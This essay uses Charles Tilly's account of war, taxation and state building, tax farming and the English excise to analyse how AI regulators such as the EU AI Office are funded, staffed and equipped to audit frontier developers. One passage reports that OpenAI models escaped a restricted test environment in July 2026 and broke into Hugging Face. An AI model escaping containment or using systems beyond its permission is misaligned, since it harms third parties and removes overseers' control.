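# Taxation, State Capacity and the Auditing of Frontier AI Developers: Tilly's Account and What It Predicts

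## What do state capacity and the funding of regulators have to do with AI?

Governments have begun to pass laws that let public officials examine the companies building the most advanced AI systems. A legislature can grant that power in a single clause, but using it requires paying people who understand the systems. Social scientists call a state's ability to carry out its decisions "state capacity". Much of what they know about it comes from the history of taxation, because rulers who wanted money had to build organisations to collect it.

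The European Union shows how far a regulator's powers can exceed its use of them. Its AI Act of 2024 put the European Commission in charge of supervising the makers of general-purpose AI models, a job done by the Commission's AI Office. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's published text, allows the Office to test a model itself and the Commission to appoint outside experts to do so. Since July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) has allowed officials to demand a model's source code, its weights (the numbers produced by training that hold what the model has learned), and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. Officials may also order the company to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what they do.

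Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks the Office's powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over advanced AI. The same article describes the unit that would use them as small, and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as "thinner still". The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August. Fewer people can examine a model closely enough to verify the developers' answers than can read them.

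Charles Tilly (1929–2008) was an American sociologist who worked mainly on Europe since 1500. He wrote 51 books and more than 600 articles, according to *University Mourns Charles Tilly*, an obituary from Columbia University, his last employer. He argued that European states acquired their administrations while raising money for war. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1985) called the tax offices, courts and account keepers a "by-product" of that effort, which no ruler had set out to create. If he was right, the way a government raises money can affect what else it is able to do, including inspecting companies. But Tilly's essay is about kings and armies, and Christoph's article doesn't discuss state formation, so the link between the two subjects is an inference.

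### State capacity and its parts

*State Capacity in Historical Political Economy* (Dincecco and Wang, 2022), a survey of the field, defines state capacity as "the state's ability to attain its intended policy goals". Researchers look for indirect signs of this ability because they cannot observe it and states do not always use all of it.

Revenue is the best-documented sign of state capacity because governments kept their accounts. Historians have assembled budget figures back to 1500 for the larger European states and back to the year 1 for China. The kind of tax matters as well as the amount. Dincecco and Wang use income tax's share of total tax revenue as a measure for modern states, because an income tax only works if the government can check what people declare.

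Rulers need to know who lives where in order to tax or draft people, but this information is harder to measure. One index that Dincecco and Wang describe records whether a state had a census, registers of births and deaths, a population register, a statistical agency and a statistical yearbook.

Enforcement, meaning the ability to make people comply, fits less neatly into Dincecco and Wang's scheme. Their third measure is administrative reach, such as the number of post offices in each American county or the distance from a Colombian town to the nearest royal road. It shows where the state had people in place, which is a condition of enforcing anything. They also cite the political scientists Berwick and Christia, who instead divide state capacity into extraction, coordination and compliance. Compliance is close to enforcement in the ordinary sense.

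An AI regulator has the same parts. Revenue is its budget. Information is its knowledge of which models exist, what they can do and how their makers tested them. Enforcement is its ability to get a developer to hand something over or change something. A shortage of one can waste the others. For example, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, which Christoph estimates would be more than 9 billion euros for Alphabet, Google's parent company, but officials will have trouble using that threat if they cannot tell whether a model breaks the rules.

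Dincecco and Wang expect that a state strong on one measure will usually be strong on all of them, so any one measure can stand in for capacity as a whole. They note an exception in a footnote, citing a study by Skocpol and Finegold of the American government's economic programmes in the 1930s, which found that high capacity in one area of policy need not carry over to another. The exception probably matters more than the rule for AI, because a government may collect income tax from tens of millions of households and still employ hardly anyone who can test an advanced model.

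Most governments of the past could not have raised much more money even if they had wanted to, so Dincecco and Wang think the modern debate over whether states are unable or merely unwilling to tax makes little sense for earlier centuries. The debate does apply to rich states now, and when one of them leaves a regulator short of staff, it is more likely because it chose to spend the money elsewhere than because it could not raise enough.

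### Whom the regulators check, and how

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost anything. A California State Assembly analysis of the state's frontier AI bill, SB 53, describes frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law covers companies that "trained or initiated the training" of models using very large amounts of computing power, and that it puts large frontier developers in a separate category. A bank that runs its customer service on another company's model is therefore not a frontier developer. New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, and its amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828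 2026*.

People use the terms "model evaluation", "audit" and "inspection" loosely when discussing checks on frontier AI developers. A model evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using evidence that the developer does not solely control. An inspection is a firsthand examination of premises, records or systems under a legal power, with or without the company's consent.

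Suppose a developer has promised to test every model for dangerous biological knowledge and to hold back any model that fails. An evaluator questions the model and tries to get around its refusals. An auditor checks whether the developer ran its tests, whether it ran them on the version it later sold, and who signed off when a result was bad. An inspector visits with the authority to take the test records. The developer could pass the evaluation and fail the audit if its model is harmless but nobody at the company ever checked.

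In practice, evaluations, audits and inspections overlap. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lists two purposes for an "evaluation": checking whether a developer complies with the Act when its documents do not settle the matter, and investigating risks on a European scale. The first kind of evaluation makes up much of an audit. Both kinds also resemble an inspection, because a developer that refuses access faces a fine. But while evaluations need engineers, audits also need people who can read a company's internal records and notice what is missing from them.

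### Four ways to pay a regulator

General taxation funds most public bodies. The money reaches them through an appropriation, a grant by a legislature from general revenue, usually made each year. The annual vote is an old safeguard. Many of the scholars whom Dincecco and Wang survey hold that a strong state stays within bounds only if parliament controls taxes, can veto new spending and can audit past spending. But the annual vote also leaves a regulator uncertain about its future funding. The Commission has proposed 38 more employees for the AI Office to handle enforcement, and according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the posts depend on the EU's budget for 2027. The Office's new powers began in August 2026, before that budget was settled.

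A supervisory levy is a compulsory charge on regulated firms that pays for their supervision. It spares the general taxpayer and can grow with the industry, but it also gives the firms a reason to object, and perhaps some influence, whenever the regulator wants to hire. A levy is an awkward fit for frontier AI because the industry has so few companies. An AI supervisor funded by five or six developers would lose a noticeable share of its budget if one stopped paying, while a banking supervisor can lose one bank with little effect on its funding.

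Fines are a possible third source of funding and can be enormous, but they are an unreliable way to pay a regulator's staff. A regulator cannot predict when a fine will arrive, the company may contest it for years, and there is no money if every firm obeys the law. According to Christoph's account of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months and then against several other companies, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. A regulator that kept its fines would also have a reason to pursue the violations that bring in the most money, which may not be the most dangerous ones. For that reason, governments often send the money to the treasury instead.

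Help in kind is the least visible of the four. Companies can lend staff, donate computing time, or give officials free access to their models and tools. Some of this help is compulsory in the EU. When the European Commission orders access to a model, it may also set minimum speeds and volumes for the service, so the developer in effect supplies some of the computing for its own examination. Voluntary help is more delicate because the company can withdraw it. Under the same EU rules, the Commission must check an outside expert's independence before appointing them, considering whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. The test is sensible but hard to meet, because many of the people who know how to examine a frontier model have probably worked for a company that makes one.

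### Taxes and fees

A levy and a tax look much the same to the payer because both are compulsory charges. They differ in who imposes them and how the money may be used.

A government that taxes owes the payer nothing specific in return. The money goes into a common fund, which the government may spend on anything the legislature allows, such as warships or schools. An agency, by contrast, has only the powers that a statute gives it. The statute normally sets who pays, for what purpose, and how the agency calculates the amount, often tying the total to the cost of the work. Even a modest charge needs this permission. For example, one budget bill before the New York State Senate included a part to authorise the state's energy research authority to fund some of its programmes through an assessment on gas and electric companies, which it could not have charged without legislation.

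Tilly borrowed an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane, in which a prince can keep enemies out and subjects in order for 50 million pounds but collects 75 million in taxes for the purpose. The prince keeps the remaining 25 million, which Lane called tribute. Neither Lane nor Tilly applied the example to regulators' fees, but an agency limited to recovering its costs could collect only 50 million. It would have no surplus to hire people before it needs them, or to train them for a problem that the statute did not foresee.

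So the rulers in Tilly's account and the officials in an AI regulator stand in different places. The rulers were raising money for the whole state. The officials work inside a state that already raises a great deal of it, and they are asking for a share. (The EU is an odd case, since most of its budget comes from its member states and not from taxes of its own.)

### What would have to be true

Whether Tilly's history is any use for AI depends on three separate matters, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

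Whether taxation built state capacity is a question for historians and economists, and Tilly's essay does not settle it. He wrote that the essay contained "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name", though it drew on his long study of the French state. Other scholars give more weight to geography, religion, kinship or quarrels within the elite, all of which appear in Dincecco and Wang's list of explanations for why states form.

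The evidence on whether AI regulators lack money is recent and comes mostly from budgets and staff lists. A Commission official told Soares, for example, that the AI Office's safety team had 38 people. Complaints about capacity are common. In the United States, Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for the government to rebuild its expertise at once. But a small staff does not prove that money is the obstacle. Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) attributes part of the trouble to the tests themselves, and a bigger budget will not quickly produce tests that nobody has invented. The law can also leave gaps that more staff would not close. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI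 development. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a New York Times report that the case fell into a murky area for EU enforcement because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

Tilly's history may be a poor guide to AI regulators. He warned against simply reading the future of poor countries in the twentieth century from Europe's past, and those countries were at least states with armies and tax collectors. An office with a few dozen safety staff has much less in common with Louis XIV's France. The order of events also differs, since kings sought money and acquired administrators in the process, whereas an AI regulator needs the administrators first.

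A narrower version of the idea may survive the objection. An agency that charged developers according to their revenue, or the computing power they use, would have to find out those figures and check them. It would then know things about the industry that an agency funded by an annual appropriation has no particular need to ask about. This is speculation, and neither Tilly nor the writers on the AI Office propose it, but such knowledge is the sort of by-product Tilly had in mind.

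## How, in Tilly's account, did taxation build the state?

In Tilly's account, rulers went to war against their rivals and then raised taxes because war cost more than they owned. The offices that collected the taxes outlasted the wars, and over several centuries they became a large part of the modern state.

Tilly returned to the idea for at least twenty years. His best-known sentence about it, "war made the state and the state made war", dates from *The Formation of National States in Western Europe*, a volume he edited in 1975. The 1985 essay on organised crime sets out the causes in order, and his 1990 book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States*, explains why the same pressure produced different kinds of state.

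### From war to the tax office

Tilly described the sequence in an idealised form. A great lord defeats his neighbours and comes to dominate a large territory. To hold it he needs men, weapons, food, lodging and transport, or the money to buy them, and he takes these from the people who live there. To keep doing so, he has to destroy, weaken or win over the lesser lords who stand in his way. He also needs people to assess what each household owes, collect it, record it and punish those who refuse. Tilly called acquiring the means of war and rule "extraction", a word that covers plunder, tribute and regular taxation.

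Rulers could raise money more quickly than through taxation by conquering a rich neighbour, selling their own property or seizing somebody else's. But a king can sell an estate only once, and a merchant who has just lost his goods has little left to take the following year. In the long run rulers needed credit and regular tax revenue, and collecting that revenue requires a permanent staff.

Until the sixteenth century, the English expected their kings to live on the income from royal property and to levy taxes only for war. The historian G. R. Elton, whom Tilly cites, traced the change to Henry VIII's tax bills of 1534 and 1540, which established that the Crown could levy extraordinary taxes for purposes other than war. Even after that, war caused most tax increases.

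The economic historian Richard Bean attributed the rising cost of war to the cannon, which could knock down a small castle and so favoured rulers who could afford artillery and a standing army. Tilly thought Bean had the dates wrong. New kinds of fortification soon cancelled the cannon's advantage, and the great artillery sieges of fortified cities came only in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, too late to explain why states had grown. Tilly accepted a weaker version of the argument, that after 1400 European rulers pursued larger, more permanent and more costly armed forces, and their budgets, taxes and staffs grew along with them.

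### Four activities and what each left behind

Tilly divided the uses of state violence into four activities. War making is the removal of rivals outside the ruler's territory, and state making is the removal of rivals inside it. Protection means dealing with the enemies of the ruler's clients, who in early modern Europe were mostly landlords, churchmen and the monarch's own armed followers. Extraction pays for the other three. ("State making" is confusing, because Tilly also used it for the growth of the state as a whole.)

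War making produced armies and navies, along with the services that supplied them. A standing army must be fed even in peacetime, and war industries, supply offices and eventually schools grew up around it.

State making produced what Tilly called instruments of surveillance and control. In England, the Tudor monarchs broke up the great lords' private armed bands, demolished their fortresses, discouraged them from settling disputes by force and loosened their hold over tenants. In France, Louis XIII and his chief minister Richelieu began destroying the castles of rebel lords in the 1620s. Richelieu soon declared that only the king might use force, but this took another half-century to become true.

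Providing protection led states to create courts and representative assemblies, because people who had paid for protection wanted a way to call for it. Extracting resources led states to create treasuries and accounting systems.

Each activity, done well, made the others easier. A king who had disarmed a rebellious lord could tax that lord's tenants, spend the money on soldiers, and use them against a foreign rival or another rebellious lord. The activities could also conflict. A ruler who favoured one class while crushing his domestic rivals left other classes less safe than before.

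The balance among these activities shaped the state that emerged. Tilly thought Spain put its effort into war making and neglected the rest, so its army became an independent force in politics. Venice and Holland put protection first, and the merchants they protected ended up running the government. The Papal States concentrated on fighting their internal rivals and developed an outsized police force.

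### Why merchants put up with it

European kings found many wealthy allies, even though taking other people's money by force should have made such allies hard to find. Frederic Lane's example of a prince who collects 75 million pounds in taxes, of which 25 million is tribute, partly explains why.

In the second half of the example, as Tilly retells it, a merchant pays 10 pounds of those taxes and gets secure access to world markets in return. His foreign competitors pay their own princes 15 pounds for the same access, which gives him a 5-pound advantage that Lane called a "protection rent". If the tribute falls evenly on all taxpayers, a third of the merchant's 10 pounds buys him nothing. He is still better off than his competitors, and he has a reason to support a prince who overcharges him as long as other princes charge more.

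Lane also asked how a government would behave under different owners. Citizens would keep both costs and tribute low. A monarch would try to maximize tribute. Officials would raise their own wages, which would increase costs, and would also collect tribute. Tilly added a fourth owner, a dominant class, which would take the profits and adjust the protection to suit its own businesses. That case resembles regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public, although Tilly was writing about whole states.

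Tilly thought Lane was too polite in treating taxpayers as customers, who could always decline to pay and accept the consequences. He instead compared governments to racketeers, whom he defined as people who create a threat and then charge for reducing it. Many governments fit this definition because they provoked or invented some of the dangers they offered protection from. He acknowledged that people might still find a government's other services worth the price.

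### Why costly work left larger offices

Tilly proposed that, other things being equal, the more an activity cost, "the greater was the organizational residue", meaning the administration it produced.

Tilly's classic case was Brandenburg-Prussia. It had few people and modest resources, but its rulers wanted an army that could match those of much larger neighbours. Each soldier therefore took a bigger share of what the country produced, and the government needed more officials to find and collect that share. In Tilly's view, the immense structure this created militarised and bureaucratised much of German social life.

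By the same rule, a government can raise a lot of tax with a small staff in a rich country where people already buy and sell for cash. England fitted this pattern, and Holland fitted it even better. The Dutch paid high taxes, and Tilly found it amazing how small a fiscal apparatus collected them.

The cost of collecting a tax depends on what the government taxes. Tilly took from the economist Gabriel Ardant the point that land taxes are expensive to collect, because officials have to learn who holds each field and what it yields, in village after village. Trade is cheaper to tax when it flows past a few places that the government controls. Denmark, at the entrance to the Baltic, could collect customs from ships as they passed. Britain drew much of its revenue from customs and from the excise, a tax on goods sold at home. Tilly counted both as cheap to collect, though excise officers also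 went into private businesses.

Obstacles other than poverty could also raise a state's expenses. Conquerors had a harder time in lands with powerful landlords or separate religious groups, and Spain's courts grew over centuries of subduing internal enemies. Sweden had less of both problems and managed with a small apparatus of control. Portugal built a massive structure in a failed attempt to keep its merchants' competitors out of the spice trade.

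The rule concerns how much organisation an effort leaves behind and does little to explain whether that organisation works, as the Portuguese case shows. Holland's small offices collected high taxes, so the Dutch state was strong by the revenue measure that Dincecco and Wang use. A large administration, by contrast, may be a sign that a government is struggling to get what it wants.

Tilly did not apply the rule to regulators. If it holds for them, a levy that a few very rich AI companies paid without argument would produce little administration, because it would be easy to collect.

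### Debt and the ratchet

Rulers borrowed because they needed money for war sooner than taxes could supply it. Tilly thought both Lane and Bean had underrated the importance of lenders. In September 1522, after losing Milan, Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5 percent interest to continue his war against the emperor Charles V. The city government administered the loan, which began a long series of bonds that the king repaid, or was supposed to repay, from revenues raised in Paris.

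The French debt had reached 300 million francs by 1595. When Louis XIV died in 1715, it stood at about 3 billion, equal to some eighteen years of royal revenue. The comparison with revenue is more informative than the totals because French governments manipulated the currency in those years. They also went bankrupt several times. When the Crown stopped paying the Paris bonds, it helped push the city's middle class towards the Fronde, a mid-seventeenth-century revolt.

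England started later. According to the economic historian Earl J. Hamilton, its national debt began almost from nothing in 1689, during a war with France, and grew mainly during major wars after that.

Debts and taxes usually stayed above their prewar levels after the fighting stopped. Economists call this the ratchet effect, a term that also covers spending and emergencies other than war. Tilly's main figure for it comes from Britain, where taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars, to almost three times the French level.

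That figure supports only half of the claim. It shows that war pushed taxes up, but Tilly gives no peacetime figure to show where they settled. Debt does give a reason to expect taxes to stay above their prewar level, since states still owed interest to their lenders after the war. But a permanent rise in taxes need not bring an equal rise in staff. By Tilly's corollary, Britain could raise its customs duties with much less extra administration than Prussia would have needed to collect more from its farmers.

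### Ruling through other people

Tilly claimed that every European government before the French Revolution relied on indirect rule, governing through local power holders who were not officials and kept wide discretion. His examples include English justices of the peace and the Junkers, Prussia's landlords. No king could afford a professional staff large enough to govern ordinary households directly. Even the Roman Empire had not managed this, though imperial China came much closer than any European state.

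Indirect rule was cheap but risky, because the local magnate who kept order for the king could also lead a rebellion against him. Kings therefore bought loyalty with tax exemptions, honorary offices and claims on the treasury, but every exemption reduced the revenue they were trying to increase.

Tilly's 1995 article *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* describes a French monarchy that governed through provincial assemblies, chartered guilds, hereditary military governors and judges who owned their posts. The monarchy also depended on tax farmers, private contractors who bought or leased the right to collect a tax. Louis XIII and Louis XIV raised some of the cash for their wars by selling or leasing still more privileges. Tilly wrote that this made their rule more indirect in some respects than before.

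Taxing for war can build the state, but a ruler in a hurry can also raise money by giving away part of his authority, which weakens his administration. Louis XIV had one of the most expensive armies in Europe, yet his government could still reach most of his subjects only through intermediaries.

European governments eventually replaced indirect rule by appointing their own officials down to the level of the local community and setting up police forces that answered to the government instead of to a local patron. Both changes were expensive. In France they came with the Revolution, after kings had been borrowing for war for more than two and a half centuries. The Revolution's leaders dissolved the old system of privileges and built a standard hierarchy from the national legislature down to each commune, relying at first on existing networks of merchants and lawyers. Under Napoleon the bureaucracy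 gained power of its own, and after 1799 his police minister, Joseph Fouché, created an effective national police.

### What resisting taxpayers won

Direct rule met resistance, and Tilly thought this resistance shaped the modern state as much as any plan did. In April 1793 the village of Seysses, near Toulouse, was due to choose recruits for the revolutionary army. The day before, an armed crowd gathered in the street, shouting for people to kill the "patriots", the supporters of the new regime. The regional council ordered one of its members to go there with at least two hundred National Guards, search for weapons and arrest the leaders. The villagers were to pay for the expedition. People in several nearby places also protested against the new taxes that supported the call for troops.

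An operation like the one at Seysses brings the government into a village where it has had little presence. Officials need to know who lives there, who owns a gun and who failed to appear. Tilly argued that these acts of intervening, repressing, persuading and bargaining created the institutions of direct rule, whether or not anyone intended it.

Rulers could not rely on force everywhere, so they also made concessions. In his essay, Tilly listed guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal. Rulers conceded more readily when ordinary people had powerful allies. Several popular rebellions under the Tudors changed English institutions much less than the revolution of 1640 did, because in 1640 a large part of the landed gentry had turned against Charles I. The concessions limited later rulers. A king who needed a parliament's consent for this year's tax had to expect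 its members to ask how he had spent the previous one.

Taxpayers had this influence only because the ruler needed them. Tilly later proposed that governments have to consult their citizens when the citizens' representatives deal with the assessment and collection of taxes, and when much of the revenue comes from domestic taxes. A government that relies on export income has less reason to consult its citizens. The source of a government's revenue, as well as the amount, therefore affects who can hold it to account.

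The same bargaining made armies less politically independent, which Tilly found ironic because they were also growing larger. From about 1750, European rulers relied less on foreign mercenaries and more on their own subjects. Soldiers could less easily live by robbing their own countrymen, so they depended on a separate system of housing and supply. Their pay increasingly came from legislatures "that had minds of their own". Civilian officials managed finance, supplies and long-range planning, and generals could do little without them.

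### Three paths

In Tilly's 1990 book, war puts pressure on every European state, so the amount of fighting cannot by itself explain why Venice and Russia turned out so differently. Tilly looked instead at the resources available to rulers when they came under that pressure. Many readers reduce his account to "more war, more state", which Duck of Minerva (2013), a political science blog, accepts as a plausible reading of his early work but not of the 1990 book.

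Some rulers, usually princes or monarchs, had land, peasants and armed nobles but little cash. They took men and goods by force and built large organisations to do it, a route Tilly called coercion-intensive. His examples were Brandenburg and Russia. On the capital-intensive route, taken by Genoa, other city-states and the Dutch Republic, rulers made deals with merchants and bankers and paid for armed force when they needed it. They raised money easily and had little need for a large permanent administration.

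France and England combined the two, in what Tilly called capitalised coercion. Their rulers brought cities and their wealth inside a large territory and used them productively instead of only draining them. Such a state could borrow as a trading city did and recruit soldiers from a population larger than any city's. This form eventually prevailed over the other two.

The three paths extend the 1985 rule about cost. Prussia and Holland were the extremes, since Prussia used a large apparatus to extract money from a poor country, while Holland used a small one to collect it from a rich country. The book adds that neither extreme was best, because a state with only money or only an army was exposed to rivals that had both.

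### Two limits

The first limit of Tilly's account is its shortage of evidence, which he conceded in the essay. He chose countries that illustrate each step, so they do not show how many others fit. Prussia's small population and large bureaucracy may be connected as he says, but one case cannot rule out other causes. His general claims are clear enough to test, and later researchers have tested them with data on wars and taxes.

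The second limit concerns states that got their armies from other states. Tilly argued that before the twentieth century, a European state that neglected war was likely to disappear, and states had to find most of the means of war at home. In the twentieth century, it became common for states to lend, give or sell those means to other states. The United States and the Soviet Union both armed client states, many of them former colonies. A government with a foreign supplier could have a modern army without first learning to tax its population or having to bargain with it.

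The army then arrived without the institutions that had grown up around European armies. European rulers had made agreements in return for taxes and soldiers, and if they broke them they risked losing the credit, services and expertise they depended on. A client state's generals answered to fewer people at home. If a foreign power also guaranteed the country's borders, the army easily became more powerful than every other organisation there, and its commanders had a strong incentive to take over the government.

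In the 1995 article, Tilly pointed out that other countries could copy existing models, sometimes with outside help, which the French of 1793 could not do. He did not conclude that these countries had to repeat Europe's wars to get its institutions.

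## How did tax collectors learn to inspect private businesses?

In 1643 the English Parliament was at war with Charles I and needed money, so it introduced an excise on beer, wine and other goods. Producers usually paid it. The state needed people who could go into a brewery or distillery and measure what was there to work out the tax owed. Yeomans (2018) recounts in *Taxation, State Formation and Governmentality* that the Royalists set up their own excise that same year. Parliament had created a temporary tax, but it became permanent, and in 1900 the government raised the duty on beer to pay for another war.

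The excise, for which the state paid technical staff to check private producers, is probably the closest historical parallel to auditing AI developers. Historians of the excise do not compare it with AI regulation, so the comparison is an inference.

### Renting out the right to tax

For much of the excise's first forty years, the collectors worked for private contractors called tax farmers. Parliament handed collection to these farmers in 1650. Each farmer paid the state an agreed rent and kept whatever he collected above that.

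Johnson and Koyama (2014), in *Tax farming and the origins of state capacity in England and France*, explain why rulers accepted tax farming. A king who hired his own collectors could not watch them closely, and some embezzled the money or made deals with smugglers. A tax farmer had less reason to do so because any tax he missed was his own loss.

An auction also meant the king didn't need to know much about the tax. Suppose three bidders expect to clear 100, 90 and 70 pounds from a district's salt tax. In an open auction, the first bidder wins by offering slightly more than 90, and the king gets most of the tax's value without sending anyone to the district. With more bidders, he gets closer to the full 100. But he learns little about how to collect the tax and has little reason to simplify it.

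Rulers also needed loans, and auctions were a bad way to get them. A king could borrow from a tax farmer against next year's rent, then break the lease, keep the loan and rent the tax to somebody else. The more rival bidders there were, the less he lost by doing this, so a sensible farmer would lend him very little. In France, only a third of the leases between 1598 and 1655 ran their full term.

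Both monarchies responded by merging their tax farms and handing them to a small group of financiers, which Johnson and Koyama call a cabal. A king who cheated the cabal had no rival group to turn to and would have to collect the tax himself, at a higher cost. In their model, he repays a loan of size *x* only if

δ ≥ (*x* − Δ*V*) / (*x* + Δ*V*)

Here δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the king gives to future income compared with money today. Δ*V* is a quarter of the gap between what the tax is worth when the cabal collects it and what it is worth when the king does. With a loan of 30 and a Δ*V* of 10, the king repays only if δ is at least 0.5. If his own officials get better at collecting and Δ*V* falls to 5, δ must be at least 0.71, so an impatient king is more likely to default.

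The king gave up revenue in return for the cabal's loans. In the model, he always receives less from a cabal than from a competitive auction. The historian Robert Ashton, whom Johnson and Koyama cite, found that the early Stuart kings did not try to maximize the customs rent, because they regarded the low rent as payment for the farmers' other services.

A king who has given up auctions gains more from making taxes cheaper to collect, for example by imposing standard weights and measures. Johnson and Koyama therefore expect cabals to encourage investment in state capacity. They counted French royal rulings that regulated local lords' tolls, courts, land registers and measures. The number jumped after the Crown's main outside source of credit collapsed in 1559, and again after 1661, when Louis XIV's finance minister, Jean-Baptiste Colbert, was merging the tax farms. The timing fits their argument,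 but Colbert had other reasons to want a more uniform kingdom, and counting rulings doesn't show which reasons led to them.

### Why England stopped and France did not

In 1604 England merged its main customs farms, the leases that let private businessmen collect customs duties. By 1640 the customs farmers supplied 37 percent of the king's revenue and were among his main lenders. Parliament took their leases away in 1641, and Charles II restored the surviving farmers after 1660. His government cancelled the customs contract in 1671 and the excise contract in 1683, and salaried officials took over both taxes.

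Historians have blamed the Crown's break with the customs farmers in 1671 on the cost of a war with the Dutch and on a quarrel between the Lord Treasurer and the head of a new syndicate. Johnson and Koyama think it would have happened anyway. Customs administration had improved under the farmers, which made it easier for the Crown to do without them. The Treasury was also asking tax farmers for information. In May 1667 it ordered the excise farmers of London, Middlesex and Surrey to prepare a statement, in a letter published by British History Online.

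Some ministers were reluctant to end tax farming. The Earl of Danby, Lord Treasurer from 1673, thought it would be disastrous to do so before the Crown had found another source of credit. The excise farmers lent the Crown 250,000 pounds in 1677. But direct collection let the government keep the farmers' profits. According to *Optimal Rent Extraction in Pre-Industrial England and France* (2005), English public finances improved dramatically, compared both with the old system and with France.

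France merged its tax farms into a single Company of General Farms in 1681 and kept it for more than a century. The Scottish financier John Law tried to replace it with direct collection after 1716, but he appointed thirty of the company's tax farmers to run the new system. When his bank collapsed in 1720, the government considered only the company's original members competent to take back tax collection.

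By then the company was hard to remove. In October 1783 the finance minister, d'Ormesson, cancelled its lease. Investors immediately demanded repayment of 30 million livres of the company's notes, and its members told Louis XVI what would happen to his credit if they defaulted. Within days he dismissed d'Ormesson and restored the lease. Johnson and Balla, in *Fiscal Crisis and Institutional Change in the Ottoman Empire and France*, find that French tax farmers organised well enough to constrain their king, but Ottoman tax farmers could not. The revolutionaries abolished the company in 1790 and guillotined 28 tax farmers in 1794.

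Governments that rely on private AI evaluators could face a milder version of Louis XVI's problem, since it is hard to dismiss the only people who know how to do the work. The French company was even harder to dismiss because it had also lent the king money. But tax farming did not always weaken the state. The Dutch Republic could borrow elsewhere, so it kept auctioning small tax farms, mostly for six months or a year at a time, and in the seventeenth century it had the most effective tax system in Europe.

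### Measuring a vat

After 1683 the English excise needed its own experts. Its officers were called gaugers because much of their work was gauging, or calculating how much liquid a vessel held. Charles Leadbetter wrote a manual for them, *The Royal gauger*, whose title page is reproduced by the Grub Street Project. The book taught officers to measure cisterns, coppers and casks "both by pen and sliding rule". It also explained their duties for malt, soap, starch, candles, hops, tea, leather and paper.

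The simplest vessel to measure is a round vat with straight sides. The officer measures the width, dips a rod to find the depth of the beer, and works out the volume. A vat 60 inches across with 40 inches of beer in it holds about 113,000 cubic inches. The ale gallon was 282 cubic inches, so the brewer owes tax on about 400 gallons. Most vessels were harder to measure. A cask bulges in the middle, and a half-empty cask lying on its side is harder still, so officers needed tables, a slide rule and some geometry.

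Officers also had to test the strength of spirits. They used a hydrometer, a float that sinks deeper in stronger spirit because alcohol is lighter than water.

The *Taxation Act 1691* set rules for both gaugers and brewers. A gauger had to leave the brewer a written note of the quantity and quality he had recorded, or pay a penalty of 40 shillings. The brewer could show the note if he disputed the bill, and a superior could compare it with the gauger's own books. Brewers could not cart away part of a batch before the whole was finished unless they gave notice. Without that rule, some of the beer could have left before the gauger arrived.

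### Keeping the officers honest

Excise officers could take bribes to measure a brewer's vats wrongly, and the excise tried to prevent this through the way it hired, paid and moved its staff. *Policing the Ports* (Sweeting, 2018) summarises the historian John Brewer's account of these rules. Candidates had to be married and take a mathematics examination. The commissioners who ran the service paid wages and pensions, so officers did not live on fees from the people they taxed. Officers moved to new districts often, before they could become too friendly with the local brewers. Senior officers checked their paperwork and disciplined them, and anyone who uncovered a fraud received a reward.

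The service covered the whole country. By 1770 it had 53 regional "collections", where "footwalkers" and "outriders" did most of the calculating and collecting, according to slides from the University of Warwick's *Alcohol and the fiscal military state*.

The central accounts were detailed. The excise accounts for the year to June 1710, in British History Online's *Declared Accounts*, show that Edward Hyrne, a former collector in the port of London, owed 101 pounds, 9 shillings and 6¾ pence. The following year's accounts list the same debt, so the commissioners knew exactly what he owed but had not collected it.

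Patronage continued alongside examinations. In 1840, according to the BHS Project, a new officer needed a nomination from the Treasury or from one of the excise commissioners, who reserved some places for the sons of officers with very large families. Officers could also move into the kinds of business they inspected. William Hardy, an excise officer in Norfolk in the 1760s, later became a brewer.

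Brewer thought that the excise came closer than any other government agency in eighteenth-century Europe to the sociologist Max Weber's idea of a bureaucracy. A 1990 review of his book in The New York Review of Books was more sceptical. It cited Duncombe Park, a huge country house built by the first two Receivers-General of the Excise, as a reason to doubt that Parliament had ended corruption at the top. The rules that Sweeting lists mostly governed the gaugers, the officers who did the measuring, so Brewer may be right about them even if their superiors got rich.

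### Evasion and protest

Brewers had many ways to respond to the excise officers who measured their beer. Zythophile's *Brewer accused of getting excise men drunk in order to avoid paying tax* reprints an old report of two officers who came to measure the beer at Mr Harwood's brewhouse near Shoreditch, found some of his men drinking, and got thoroughly drunk with them. Meanwhile a surveyor, who was senior to them, arrived and found a batch of beer there. Behaviour like this gave the excise reason to have its officers checked by other officers.

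Ashworth argues in *Customs and Excise* that the taxes produced a legal and an illicit economy. In a review of the book, Carvajal (2004) lists false measures, adulteration, illegal production and smuggling among the ways people avoided paying. Officials responded by specifying how producers should make taxed goods and by encouraging large, centralised premises where an officer could see the work.

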